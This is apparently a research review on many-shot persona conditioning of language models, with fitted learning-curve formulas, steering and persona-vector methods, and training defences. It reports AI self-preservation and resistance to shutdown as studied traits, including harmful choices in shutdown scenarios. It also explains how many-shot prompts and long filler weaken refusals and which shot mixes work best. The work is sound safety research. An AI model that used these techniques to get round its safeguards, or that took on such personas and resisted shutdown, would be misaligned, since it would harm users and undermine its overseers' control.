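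In the belief model with γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the crossover point is the square of the starting log odds, so it moves from about 190 shots to about 430.

| Formula | Crossover from one in a million | Crossover from one in a billion | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law (α = 1, K = 0) | 20 shots | 30 shots | 1.5 times |
| Bayesian law (0.231 per shot) | 60 shots | 90 shots | 1.5 times |
| Belief model (γ = 1, α = 0.5) | 190 shots | 430 shots | 2.25 times |

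The crossover points differ widely, but they depend on the invented rates and are not evidence for any of the formulas. The important result is in the last column, where a thousandfold suppression raises the number of shots needed by only a modest multiple. This is because all three formulas use the logarithm of the probability, which grows by only half in magnitude when the probability falls from one in a million to one in a billion. The number of shots therefore grows by a factor of 1.5^(1/α) under the power law, 1.5 under the Bayesian law, and 1.5^(1/(1−α)) under the belief model.

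The multiple could also be large. If each doubling of the shots removed only a tenth of the NLL, α in the power law would be about 0.15 and the thousandfold suppression would require about 14 times as many shots. The multiple also depends on the starting probability. Going from one in ten to one in ten thousand is also a thousandfold suppression, but it quadruples the NLL, from 2.3 to 9.2, and with α = 1 it requires four times as many shots. Under the Bayesian law, however, a thousandfold suppression requires the same 30 extra shots from almost any low starting probability.

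Anil and colleagues' wording sounds more reassuring. They write that a unit increase in the intercept requires an exponential increase in shots. Their intercept is a height on a logarithmic plot, so raising it by one unit (in natural logarithms) multiplies the NLL by about 2.7. An answer with an initial probability of one in a million would then have a probability below one in ten quadrillion. The thousandfold suppression in the example raises the intercept by only 0.4 units, so the two statements are consistent.

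None of the three groups fitted a curve to statements about self-preservation or shutdown, so there are no measured values to replace the invented ones for those traits. A zero-shot measurement would give only b, or roughly C.

### Before and after the crossover point

The formulas predict very different effects from the first few shots. Under the power law in the example, the second shot halves the NLL from 13.8 to 6.9, making the in-character answer a thousand times more likely. Under the Bayesian law, the same change takes 30 shots. The next table compares the three formulas at equal distances from their own crossover points, with the in-character answer starting at a probability of one in a million.

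| Shots, relative to the crossover point | NLL, power law | NLL, Bayesian law | NLL, belief model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 1.39 | 6.9 | 4.1 |
| Equal | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Twice | 0.35 | 0.000001 | 0.003 |
| Four times | 0.17 | less than 10^(−17) | 0.000001 |

A model that followed the power law would give the in-character answer a probability of 25% halfway to the crossover and 84% at four times the crossover, so the switch would be gradual. Under the belief model, the probability would be below 2% halfway there and 99.7% at twice the crossover. Someone testing a model with short prompts could see a gradual switch coming, but the sampled answers may show almost no sign of a steep one.

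Far past the crossover point, the belief model's NLL is approximately

e^(−b) · e^(−γN^(1−α)),

which eventually falls faster than any power law, whatever its exponent. On logarithmic axes the curve would bend downwards instead of staying straight. The Bayesian law falls faster still if P⁺ is 1. If P⁺ is lower, the NLL stops at −ln P⁺, so a ceiling of 0.98 would hold it at about 0.02.

The published curves look more like a power law in this region, since they stay nearly straight on logarithmic axes. But they are averages over many questions, and an average can have a different shape from the individual curves.

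Past the crossover, the Bayesian law with a ceiling of 1 gives each question an NLL that decays roughly as e^(−rn), where r is the gain in log odds per shot. Suppose r differs between questions and follows a gamma distribution (a common family of skewed distributions) with shape α and mean α/n_c. The average of these exponentials over the questions is then exactly (1 + n/n_c)^(−α), which is a bounded power law. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* similarly associates exponential curves with uniform environments and power laws with environments that contain a long tail of rare situations.

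A straight line in the averaged data could therefore come from a model that follows a power law on every question, or from one that switches abruptly on each question at a different rate. Plotting each question's NLL separately would help distinguish the two. Bigelow and colleagues also note their formula fits averages of model behaviour better than the raw data, so their results don't establish what happens on a single question either.

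### How well the formulas fit

Arora and colleagues compared the Bayesian law with the power law, the bounded power law and a logistic curve in log n, which levels off at both ends much like the bounded power law. They began with small language models they had trained from scratch on synthetic text, following the recipe in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. The text came from five hidden Markov models in equal proportions, so the correct priors were known. The table shows the errors as a share of the average probability.

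| Formula | Error when fitted to the whole curve | Error when forecasting from the first 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian law | 0.028 | 0.049 |
| Power law | 0.027 | 0.062 |
| Logistic curve | 0.027 | 0.081 |
| Bounded power law | 0.027 | 0.114 |

The logistic curve fit the whole learning curve most closely, with an error of 0.0268 against 0.0279 for the Bayesian law, but the differences between the formulas are tiny. They differ much more in forecasting error. The Bayesian law forecast best, while the bounded power law, which has an extra parameter, had almost twice the error of the plain power law.

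The Bayesian law's advantage is fragile, however. When Arora and colleagues used the first 10% of the curve, the average error was about 0.044 for the Bayesian law and 0.042 for the power law, and the power law remained slightly more accurate with 20% and 50%. The Bayesian result also depends on a simplification that forces several of the law's probabilities to be equal. Without it, the forecasting error was 0.182, the highest of all.

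Fitting the Bayesian law to the learning curves recovered priors that were noisy but roughly equal, as they should have been. The other formulas cannot match this success because their parameters do not represent priors.

On real models, the laws fit about equally well. Across seven tuned models and six datasets, the average errors ranged from 0.160 for the logistic curve to 0.168 for the power law, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. For the dark-triad traits alone, averaging the published errors gives about 0.050 for the logistic curve and the bounded power law, and about 0.054 for the Bayesian law and the power law. The Bayesian law fit better than the plain power law on the largest Llama model but worse on most of the Gemma results. All of these errors come from fitting whole curves, and Arora and colleagues tested forecasting only on the synthetic data.

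Bigelow and colleagues report a correlation of 0.98 between the belief model's predictions and the probabilities they measured on Llama 3.1, for data left out of the fit. They left out all the data for a given steering strength and predicted it with a formula fitted to prompts of up to 128 shots at other strengths. The correlation therefore shows that one set of parameters can describe a family of related curves, but not that data from up to 10 shots are enough to forecast what happens at 100.

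The same qualification applies to their predictions of the crossover point, which correlated with the measured values at 0.97 on Llama 3.1, 0.97 on Gemma-2-9B and 0.91 on Qwen-2.5-7B. On the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, the correlation for the probabilities was again 0.98, although this model began to match the persona after only a few shots. For traits that Llama was more likely to endorse from the start, the correlation fell to 0.87. Correlation is also unaffected by errors that shift or stretch all the predictions equally, so it cannot be compared with the errors that Arora and colleagues report.

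Both groups fitted their formulas to probabilities instead of NLLs. Probabilities barely change near 100%, so the region where the formulas disagree most hardly affects the results. The comparisons support using any of these formulas to describe when a model switches persona, but give little basis for choosing between them beyond that point.

### Is in-context learning Bayesian?

The Bayesian law and the belief model treat a language model as though it weighed evidence about who is speaking. Arora and colleagues say their results are compatible with a Bayesian interpretation, but they do not claim to have proved it, because non-Bayesian formulas fit equally well.

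The theoretical support is also limited. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out that the proof in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* does not cover arbitrary natural-language prompts. But the 2026 paper also describes controlled tests in which small transformers (the type of network behind current language models) came close to the exact Bayesian answer. Only experiments can show whether a much larger model does anything similar with a psychopathy questionnaire.

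The martingale property offers one way to test whether a language model updates like a Bayesian reasoner. A Bayesian reasoner's expected belief after seeing new evidence equals its current belief, because any change it could foresee would already be part of that belief. *Martingale Score* (2025) describes this as the defining characteristic of Bayesian rationality. Suppose a model assigns a 30% probability to an in-character answer. A researcher has the model generate an answer, adds the exchange to the prompt, and measures the probability again. It might rise to 44% in the 30% of runs where the answer was in character and fall to 24% in the other 70%. The average is still 30%, so the model passes. The model would fail if the average moved steadily in one direction as the researcher repeated the process.

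Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, ran tests of this kind. According to *From Drift to Coherence* (2026), they found violations on several synthetic and toy tasks and concluded that language models are not Bayesian in general. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) attributes the failure to predictions that drift instead of converging, as a true Bayesian's would. *From Drift to Coherence* develops a way to stabilize the predictions so that the property holds, which suggests that models do not already have it.

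This is serious evidence against a literal Bayesian account, but it is only indirectly relevant to many-shot conditioning. The martingale test feeds a model its own answers, whereas researchers in a persona experiment choose answers that all fit the character, so even a perfect Bayesian's belief in that character would rise steadily. A model could therefore drift when fed its own answers and still respond to chosen shots along a curve that the Bayesian law describes well.

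The order of the examples provides another test. If the shots are independent draws from one source, their order carries no information and a Bayesian reasoner should ignore it. The three formulas also depend only on the number of shots. But order often affects language models, including even the small ones in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. The persona curves average over many random orders, which hides this effect, but it remains in individual prompts.

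In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and Sheaib (2025) argue that sensitivity to order should not count as a simple refutation of the Bayesian account, and they measure how much prediction error it adds. On a task similar to predicting flips of a biased coin, the error of two Qwen2.5 models given 256 observations was 0.020 and 0.011 bits per prediction higher than that of an exact Bayesian. Their predictions were also closer to the Bayesian answer than to the observed frequencies.

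An error of 0.020 bits is about 0.014 nats, the unit of the NLL here. It would barely move a crossover point at an NLL of 0.69, but it is 14 times as large as an NLL of 0.001. If errors on questionnaires are similar, which nobody has shown, the Bayesian approximation would be good enough to estimate when a persona takes over but useless for the far end of the curve, where the NLL is near zero.

The departures can also go beyond small errors. Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal, in *Surprising Deviations from Bayesian View in In-Context Learning*, trained transformers on several families of mathematical functions. Some of these models learned to handle families that their training had not included. A reasoner whose prior covered only the training families would have given the new ones no weight, so the models had learned something broader. In some cases, this ability appeared early in training and disappeared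 as the model fitted its training data more closely. For personas, this means a prior estimated from a learning curve may not match how often a character appears in the training text, and a prompt might produce a character that the text never contained.

Researchers still disagree about whether in-context learning is Bayesian. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) describes the Bayesian view as common and cites Falck and colleagues as dissenting. The answer makes little difference to estimates of how many shots offset a thousandfold suppression, because the power law gives a similar multiple without assuming Bayesian inference. Stronger claims depend on the answer. For example, Anil and colleagues cite a theorem by Wolf and colleagues that a sufficiently long prompt can bring out any behaviour a model is capable of, which assumes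 that the model performs Bayesian inference over its prompt.

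## Control conditions and measurements inside the model

The learning curves show when in-character answers take over, but not what the model has learned from the shots. It may have picked up a character, in which case it should answer like a psychopath on other subjects too. It may instead have learned a rule for labelling statements, such as giving the opposite of its usual answer. Or its trained habits may weaken as the prompt grows, whatever the prompt contains. The difference matters for questions about self-preservation, because a malevolent character would probably object to being switched off, whereas a rule about callous statements would not apply.

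### What each explanation predicts

Suppose a model answers, without any shots, that it would accept being shut down. It is then given a hundred psychopathy shots and one more question. The table shows the expected answer under each explanation. In the last column, neutral text of the same length replaces the shots.

| What has changed in the model | New psychopathy item | Self-preservation item | True statement about the world | Psychopathy item after neutral text |
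|---|---|---|---|---|
| It has adopted a malevolent character | In character | Probably self-preserving | "Yes" | Usual answer |
| It reverses its usual answers | In character | Self-preserving | "No" | Usual answer |
| It endorses callous statements only | In character | Accepts shutdown | "Yes" | Usual answer |
| Its habits have weakened with length | Near chance | Near chance | Less reliable | Near chance |

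The many-shot questionnaire studies drew the final question from the same trait as the shots, so a model would give the same answer whether it was playing a character or following either labelling rule. A true statement such as "The Earth orbits the Sun" separates these possibilities better, because a model playing a psychopath would agree with it (unless the character is also a habitual liar), while a model that reverses its usual answers would not.

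If psychopathy shots changed a model's answer about shutdown, the model might have adopted a malevolent character, or it might be reversing its answers in general. A researcher would need the factual question as well as the self-preservation item to tell which. Both explanations may also be partly right.

### Prompt length

Weakened habits alone cannot explain the questionnaire results, so the content of the shots must also matter. A model that had only become erratic would score about 50% on the evenly split items, whereas Claude 2.0 reached nearly 100%. In Arora and colleagues' experiments, shots with the opposite answers also moved the tuned Llama 3.1 towards the opposite character.

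Prompt length could still account for part of the effect. If an in-character answer starts at an NLL of 7, a long prompt that merely makes the model erratic would bring the NLL most of the way to the crossover point, and the content of the shots would only have to account for the rest. Placing neutral text of the same length before the trait question would measure the effect of length, but Bigelow and colleagues did not include that control.

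Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) separated the effects of prompt length and content in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, though they tested harmful requests rather than trait questionnaires. They filled prompts of up to 128,000 tokens with harmful examples, harmless examples, ordinary prose or meaningless text, then gave Llama and Qwen models 50 clearly harmful requests. Prompt length predicted compliance better than the number of examples did. Harmless and meaningless filler could weaken refusals as much as harmful examples did.

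As the prompts grew, compliance in these curves typically rose, fell and rose again, whereas in the persona curves the probability of an in-character answer climbs steadily to a plateau. The main experiments also began with an instruction that gave the model a role. When Kim and colleagues used a safe instruction instead, the models mostly resisted until the prompt was close to its maximum length. The filler was therefore weakening the models' resistance to an instruction already in the prompt.

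Refusal also differs from a yes/no answer because a model that loses the habit of refusing will usually do what the user asked, which is enough to produce the harmful result. If a model loses its habitual answers on a balanced questionnaire, it will only score at chance.

Kim and colleagues ran a smaller comparison on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 before instruction tuning. Harmful examples made this model more compliant and harmless ones did not, as one would expect if it were just learning from the examples. After instruction tuning, the model resisted harmful examples better but became more vulnerable to long runs of harmless ones. This suggests that tuned models learn from the examples and that long prompts also weaken their trained refusals. If trained deference resembles refusal in this respect, a long prompt might weaken it even without any power-seeking answers. This is a conjecture,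 since Kim and colleagues did not ask about shutdown.

### Harmless personas and swapped labels

Moral nihilism also produced the characteristic curve, so the curve does not require a malevolent character. Bigelow and colleagues also fitted the same formula to more desirable traits, such as an interest in science.

A smooth rise to a plateau can also occur without a persona, so it is not evidence that the language model has adopted a character. The belief model also fit the financial news experiment, in which the shots permuted the sentiment labels. Its predictions for held-out data correlated with the measured probabilities at 0.96, close to the 0.98 for the personas.

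The model needed substantially more shots to learn the permuted labels than to match a persona. One possible reason is that pretraining text contains many psychopaths and nihilists, so the model only has to recognize one, while it has to work out the permuted labels from scratch. But the label task also has three possible answers instead of two, and its sentences are about company finances, so the comparison is only weak evidence for this explanation. Reversing the answers to simple factual questions would be a better control, because it keeps the yes/no format and removes the persona.

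### Speaker labels and changes of topic

In the usual many-shot prompt, a user label precedes each question and an assistant label precedes each answer. Anil and colleagues varied these labels in the task where the shots show an assistant insulting its users. They swapped the labels, translated them into another language, or replaced them with "Question" and "Answer". These changes shifted the intercept substantially but barely changed the exponent. The labels affected how likely an insult was at the start, but additional shots lowered the NLL at about the same rate.

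Anil and colleagues suggest that the intercept moved because post-training had used the standard labels. If so, the assistant persona is partly tied to the assistant label. They also found that, as shots accumulated, the model's internal representations of the substitute labels came to resemble those of the ordinary user and assistant labels. The model was apparently inferring from the dialogue which speaker was which. It would have to do this whether it was adopting a character or learning a rule about the second speaker's replies.

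Changing the topic of the shots is more informative. Anil and colleagues tested Claude 2.0 on requests involving deception after shots about other kinds of harmful request. Shots that were all about discrimination had no effect on how the model responded to the deception requests. Shots covering every category except deception worked as well as shots about deception itself. Most of the other categories followed the same pattern.

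A Bayesian reading can explain this. Shots about discrimination are equally consistent with an assistant that complies with any request and one that complies only with requests of that kind. Varied shots rule out the second. A prompt containing only psychopathy items is similarly narrow, so by analogy it might not change answers about shutdown. The analogy is imperfect because Anil and colleagues tested written replies to requests.

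By contrast, Kim and colleagues found no consistent advantage for examples on varied topics over examples on a single topic. They suggest that the source of the examples may explain the difference, since they used existing public datasets, while Anil and colleagues generated theirs with a model that had no harmlessness training. Length may also have had such a large effect in Kim and colleagues' prompts that it hid any effect of topic.

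### Can a model infer who is speaking?

The character explanation requires a model to infer a speaker's identity from its behaviour, then use that identity to predict behaviour it has not seen. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) tested this with invented chatbots. The researchers fine-tuned models on written descriptions of the chatbots, one of which, Pangolin, replies in German. They then showed the models examples of a chatbot's behaviour in a conversation and asked for its name. After the German replies, the fine-tuned models gave "Pangolin" a higher probability than models without that training. The fine-tuned models also became better at identifying how the chatbot behaves.

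These models combined examples in the prompt with facts from their training. A model that reads psychopathic answers might similarly draw on what it has read about psychopaths, including how they would react to a threat. The distinction between a character and a labelling rule is not always sharp, because a character's defining trait can be a reversal rule. Another of the invented chatbots, Albatross, for example, answers yes/no questions incorrectly.

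Other evidence suggests that models represent personality when they read dialogue. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) identified 385 directions in the activations of Qwen 2.5-7B, each corresponding to a personality trait. The researchers then gave the model quotations from 256 fictional characters that they had not used to build the directions. The quotations contained almost no explicit trait words. For each character, they compared the model's activations along these directions with the character's personality profile. The median correlation was 0.33 over all traits and 0.40 over the half that the researchers had defined most reliably. None of 10,000 random rearrangements of the traits did as well. The correlations are moderate, however, and hundreds of words of dialogue reveal more about a speaker's manner than a series of "Yes" and "No" answers.

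Simulations of real people give less support to the character explanation. *HugAgent* (2025), a benchmark for simulating individuals, gives a model a participant's answers and asks it to predict how that person's beliefs will change. The answers helped within a domain, but GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 39.3% when it was given a different participant's answers. The models also did not keep a person's identity consistent across domains, which the paper attributes to "associative context matching".

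If the same is true of questionnaires, psychopathy shots would help a model respond to similar statements about callousness but do little for questions about shutdown. However, the participants in *HugAgent* had individual combinations of opinions that a model could not have seen before. A psychopath is closer to a stock character, so a model may more easily infer the rest of the persona.

### Narrow examples and broad misalignment

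Fine-tuning a model on narrow examples, such as insecure code or subtly harmful medical advice, can make it give malicious answers on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Afonin and colleagues in which narrow examples in the prompt had the same effect without fine-tuning. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) links emergent misalignment from fine-tuning to internal features that represent misaligned personas, and Vetter and colleagues found similar features in four open-weight models.

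When a model becomes broadly misaligned after narrow examples, that is evidence that it has learned more than a purely local labelling rule, because such a rule would not affect behaviour outside its own subject. This does not show which other traits will change or by how much, so self-preservation could be among the most or least affected.

### Examples of one trait, questions about another

The most direct test would be to put example answers showing one trait in the prompt and then ask about a different trait, such as self-preservation. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) came closest to running this test in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*. They increased one trait at a time in a model and measured the effect on 24 traits, including narcissism, power-seeking, resource acquisition and self-preservation. In one version of the experiment, they increased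 the trait with eight example answers in the prompt, and in others with a written instruction, fine-tuning on 50 example answers, or reinforcement learning.

The models wrote free-form answers to at least 100 test questions per trait, and another language model scored each answer from 0 to 100. Hunter and colleagues converted the scores to log odds and divided them by each trait's standard deviation to make effects comparable across traits. They removed or rewrote questions whose answers also revealed several other traits, because this overlap could create false connections between traits.

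Hunter and colleagues ran the in-context version on Qwen3.5-9B and on the pretrained model it was made from. Eight examples of a trait failed to raise that trait in 6 of 24 cases on the tuned model and in 2 of 24 on the pretrained one. The researchers excluded these cases from the rest of the analysis.

When an intervention worked, other traits changed too. Across all methods, their average change, whether up or down, was about a quarter of the change in the target trait, and the ratio was similar for each method, including examples in the prompt. This is more than a rule confined to one trait would produce, but much less than one would expect if every prompt brought out a complete villain, though many of the 24 traits have little to do with villainy.

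The side effects of in-context examples depended on post-training. In the pretrained model, in-context examples and fine-tuning changed largely the same traits, with a rank correlation of 0.67 between the two patterns of change. In the post-trained model, the correlation was only 0.16. Fine-tuning studies of emergent misalignment may therefore poorly predict how examples in the prompt will affect a chat assistant.

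Hunter and colleagues used factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of traits that rise and fall together, on 19 of the traits, combining all the methods. Narcissism, power-seeking and resource acquisition belonged to the same group, with loadings of 0.86, 0.81 and 0.51. A loading runs roughly from −1 to 1 and measures how closely a trait follows its group. Self-preservation did not belong to any group. Its largest loading was −0.07, averaged over three models whose results differed on where it belonged.

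In these experiments, a general rise in narcissism and power-seeking poorly predicted changes in self-preservation. This is a serious objection to extrapolating from the traits that Anil and colleagues tested. Those traits may follow similar curves because each prompt displayed the trait being measured, and self-preservation may likewise need shots that display it.

Hunter and colleagues also had Claude Opus 5.5 predict the side effects of fine-tuning from correlations between traits in human psychology. The predictions were reasonably good for narcissism and power-seeking, where they correlated with the actual effects at 0.49 to 0.71, but not for self-preservation, where the correlation was −0.14. Some of the fine-tuning runs that raised self-preservation had nothing to do with malevolence. Training a model to claim that it is sentient raised self-preservation by 1.10 standard deviations,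 and training it in deontological (rule-based) ethics raised it by 0.57. A model's answers about survival may depend more on what it says about its own nature than on how callous it is.

Part of the apparent carry-over is unrelated to the trait in the examples. Hunter and colleagues fine-tuned models on data designed to display no particular trait, and the models' traits still changed. On Qwen3.5-9B, the changes common to many fine-tuning runs pointed towards the pretrained model, with a correlation of 0.88. A many-shot cross-trait test would therefore need neutral shots as a control, because a partial return to the pretrained model's answers could otherwise be mistaken for a malevolent character.

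The study does not replace such a test, because it always used eight examples and so can't show how the effect changes with their number. It also ran each combination of trait, method and model only once. Its example answers were in ordinary prose, whose tone carries hints of other traits. One-word answers would leave less room for such hints. With questionnaires, a researcher could put 128 psychopathy shots before a self-preservation item, repeat the test with neutral shots and with factual questions, and compare the results with the table above.

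### Activation steering

Researchers can also change a model's answers without changing the prompt. Each layer of a language model produces a vector of activations as the model processes text. In activation steering, researchers add another vector to these activations to make a particular behaviour more or less likely.

Bigelow and colleagues made their steering vectors by contrast. They averaged a layer's activations over questionnaire items followed by the in-character answer, did the same for items followed by the opposite answer, and subtracted the second average from the first. Because the items are evenly split between "Yes" and "No", the words themselves largely cancel. The difference, d, should represent what the in-character answers have in common. Steering then replaces an activation vector v with

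v + m·d,

where m is the strength of the intervention. A positive m pushes the model towards the persona and a negative m pushes it away.

Adding this to the belief model gives

log odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α),

where a is the change in log odds for each unit of steering. As before, b is the log odds without shots or steering, and γN^(1−α) is the contribution of N shots. The crossover point becomes

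N\*(m) = (−(a·m + b)/γ)^(1/(1−α)).

In the earlier example, training that made an in-character answer a thousand times less likely moved the belief model's crossover point from about 190 shots to about 430. Steering away from the persona would do the same if it lowered the log odds by 6.9, because changing b and adding a·m have the same effect in the formula.

When effects add in log odds, the change each one makes in probability depends on the starting probability. Suppose steering multiplies the odds by ten, which adds 2.3 to the log odds. An in-character answer with a probability of 0.1% rises to only 1%, but one at 50% rises to 91%. The same steering can therefore seem much weaker with a short prompt than with a long one.

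Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula by combining 29 steering strengths with 25 shot counts, from 0 to 128, and averaging the model's probabilities over 100 prompts for each combination. This test produced the correlation of 0.97 between predicted and measured crossover points on Llama 3.1. Steering towards the persona moved the learning curve to the left and steering away moved it to the right, as the formula predicts.

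On Llama 3.1, narcissism needed more shots to reach its crossover point than the other four personas did, and mild steering had less effect on it. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that the narcissism statements give the model a weaker signal of the trait, which would reduce the effect of both shots and steering. A similar difference could arise with self-preservation, and a trait whose statements give a weak signal might be mistaken for one that post-training had suppressed more thoroughly.

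Bigelow and colleagues interpret steering as a change in the persona's prior and shots as evidence. Their data support the additivity of the two effects more directly than this interpretation, since two effects can add without either being a prior. The additivity also does not show that the model has adopted a character, because the same formula described the effect of a steering vector they made for permuted sentiment labels. A steering vector can evidently represent a labelling rule as well as a persona, and the vector for psychopathy might include a general tendency to contradict the assistant's usual answer.

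### Where steering fails

The formula holds only for moderate steering. On Llama 3.1, log odds changed in proportion to steering strength between −3 and 3 for the dark triad and between −1.5 and 1.5 for the two nihilistic personas. Stronger steering eventually brought the model to about 50%, even after many shots, probably because it disrupted the model's processing instead of strengthening the persona.

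Steering also worked only in one or a few layers, and the best layer differed between models. It had no clear effect on some models, including Microsoft's phi-4-mini. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that such a model may represent the persona in a form that adding a vector cannot change, that their method may have failed to find the right vector, or that the model may not represent the persona at all.

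Another result is harder to reconcile with the simple view that shots and steering move a model in the same direction. Bigelow and colleagues recomputed the psychopathy vector on Llama 3.1 with shots placed before the question. After they scaled all the vectors to the same length, those computed with shots had less effect than the one computed without any, even though the shots gave the model more information about the persona. The vector's direction also changed abruptly as soon as they added an example.

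They do not explain why the direction changed. If both sides of the contrast followed the same shots, the subtraction would cancel anything the shots had added to the activations, and the remaining vector might mostly represent whether the last answer fitted the pattern. Another possibility is that the model represents an in-character answer differently once it has a pattern to follow. In either case, shots and steering could have additive effects on the model's answers without acting through the same internal mechanism.

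### Persona vectors

A persona vector is a steering vector for a character trait, and researchers can also use it to measure that trait. Chen and colleagues developed a widely used version in 2025. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) describes how to extract one. Researchers instruct a model to display a trait and then not to display it, average a layer's activations over each set of replies, and take the difference. To measure the trait in new text, they calculate how far the model's activations lie along this vector.

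In *Neural Transparency* (2025), researchers had a language model write instructions that called for five levels of each trait, and the persona scores rose roughly linearly with the level. The researchers caution that the vectors may be less accurate for traits that the model often refused to display, because refusals left fewer usable replies. Malevolent traits seem especially likely to have this problem.

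The persona vector is extracted from replies to instructions that name the trait, whereas yes/no shots leave the model to infer it. Bigelow and colleagues saw changes in their psychopathy vector after a single shot, so a vector extracted from instructed replies may not match whatever the model represents after a hundred one-word answers. Researchers could test this by checking whether the persona score rises with the probability of the in-character answer as they add shots. If the answers changed but the score did not, a labelling rule would become the more plausible explanation.

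Persona vectors seem to form before a model is trained as an assistant. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted them from successive stages of a model's pretraining and used them to steer the finished, instruction-tuned model. Vectors from early in pretraining worked, sometimes as strongly as later ones. Post-training had not removed or replaced these directions, so shots could in principle reactivate characters that the model learned before it became an assistant.

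Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Survive at All Costs*, applied the method of Chen and colleagues to self-preservation. They found that the trait correlated positively with harmful choices in scenarios that threatened a model with shutdown, and that steering along the self-preservation vector could alter those choices. They did not combine the vector with many-shot prompts. Combining them would provide an internal version of the cross-trait test. If psychopathy shots gave the model a malevolent character that wants to survive, its score on the vector should rise before anyone asks about shutdown, but if they taught it only to endorse callous statements, the score should barely change.

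## Experiments that try to train the effect away

Persona directions that form during pretraining still work in the finished assistant, so ordinary post-training leaves at least some of them in place. A developer could still try to weaken many-shot conditioning with more post-training or a different kind. Training can raise the power law's intercept, so that the in-character answer starts out less likely and needs more shots. It can lower the exponent, so that each further shot has less effect. It can also raise the floor, K, until no number of shots is enough to make the in-character answer likely.

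Most researchers who measured these changes looked at insults and replies to harmful requests, not yes/no answers to trait statements. None of the training experiments below covered self-preservation or acceptance of shutdown.

### More of the usual training

Anil and colleagues measured how the power law changed during supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the two usual stages of post-training. At several points in each stage, they tested how likely the model was to insult its user after different numbers of shots. For reinforcement learning, they did the same with replies to requests involving deception. The intercept rose as training went on, but the exponent did not fall. After training, the model was less likely to give the bad reply when the prompt had few shots, but adding shots made that reply more likely at about the same rate as before.

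According to the caption of the figure with these results, the intercept falls, but according to the main text, it rises. The main text is right about the NLL. The caption also mentions a lower zero-shot probability, which means a higher NLL, so whoever wrote it was probably thinking of a curve of probabilities.

The rise could in principle have a dull explanation. Reinforcement learning tends to make a model more confident, which pushes up the NLL of every unlikely reply even if the model's preferences stay in the same order. To check this, Anil and colleagues varied the softmax temperature, a number T that divides the logits before the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

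p_i = exp(z_i/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T).

A higher temperature spreads probability more evenly, so it should undo any change that only makes the model more confident. The experiment tested temperatures from 0.7 to 1.9 on Claude 2.0 with the insults data. The best value, 1.3, lowered the negative log-likelihood slightly, but by much less than reinforcement learning had raised it. Most of the rise therefore reflects a change in which replies the model ranks as more likely.

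The NLLs in these experiments are around 100 for insults and above 500 for deception because they cover whole written replies. An insult can be phrased in so many ways that any particular wording is improbable, even from a model that is certain to be rude. A crossover point at 0.69 therefore has no meaning here.

The curves for insults are also much shallower than those for yes/no answers. During supervised fine-tuning, the NLLs for insults all stayed between roughly 100 and 120, so no curve can have fallen by much more than a fifth. On the trait questionnaires, by contrast, Claude 2.0's NLL fell to a small fraction of its starting value.

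When training raises the NLL curve but leaves its exponent unchanged, the protection it gives depends on the size of the exponent. Suppose the NLL falls from 120 to 100 between 1 and 64 shots, which gives an exponent of about 0.04. If training then raises the whole curve by 10%, a prompt needs about nine times as many shots to reach the same NLL as before. With an exponent of 1, which is closer to the yes/no results, the same rise requires only 10% more shots. Such training could therefore give considerable protection against long harmful replies but very little against a one-word endorsement of a trait.

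Anil and colleagues accept that a higher intercept might be enough to protect a deployed model with a limited context window. They doubt that this protection will last, because other attacks can lower the intercept again.

### Training on many-shot prompts

General post-training might fail because it contains no many-shot prompts. Anil and colleagues therefore made a dataset of prompts with 1 to 10 shots, covering every combination of harmless and harmful questions and answers. The final reply was always harmless. They fine-tuned a model on up to about a billion tokens of this data and tested it with up to 30 shots. The intercept for harmful replies rose, but the exponent hardly changed.

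This fine-tuning flattened the learning curve only for harmless replies, the behaviour it rewarded. Before the training, examples of harmless replies had made further harmless replies more likely. Afterwards, the exponent for harmless replies was close to zero, because the model had learned to give them at any number of shots.

Another experiment applied reinforcement learning to a smaller model from the Claude 2.0 family. In the usual training mix, the researchers replaced the prompts that teach a model to avoid harm with many-shot prompts of up to 10 shots. The model had not yet gone through reinforcement learning, so these prompts still drew harmful replies, which the training then penalized. Over 200 steps, the intercept rose again and the exponent stayed the same. Changing the share of many-shot prompts, up to half of the mix, made no qualitative difference.

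In this run, the NLL of the harmless replies also rose, even though the training encouraged them. Anil and colleagues think the model's own style had drifted from the wording of the test replies. The same drift could account for part of the rise on harmful replies, in which case the training protected the model less than the intercept suggests.

They saw no significant change in K during supervised or reinforcement learning either, and concluded that a lasting defence has to raise K or lower the exponent. They left open whether a qualitatively different kind of fine-tuning could do this. They used 2023 models and tested only insults and harmful answers. They did not repeat the training experiments on the trait questionnaires, which had produced the clearest curves.

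### Fine-tuning and preference training on synthetic data

The power law describes how a curve moves during training but not what has changed in the model. In the Bayesian law, training might lower the prior of an unwanted behaviour, or it might damage the model's knowledge of how to produce that behaviour, which would lower the ceiling that the curve approaches. Arora and colleagues tried to separate these effects in the small models they had trained on text from five hidden Markov models. These models had 3 to 16 layers and about 22 to 114 million parameters. (Shallower ones did not learn from examples at all.)

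They fine-tuned each model on text from only one of the five generators, using seven amounts of data, the largest a hundred times the smallest. Then they gave it examples from the other four and tested whether it could still pick up their patterns. Those four generators represent characters that post-training discourages.

Light fine-tuning moved the prior strongly towards the favored generator but left what the model had learned about the others largely intact, so examples could bring the old patterns back. Heavier fine-tuning also lowered the best performance the model could reach on the other generators, so even a long prompt could not fully restore their patterns.

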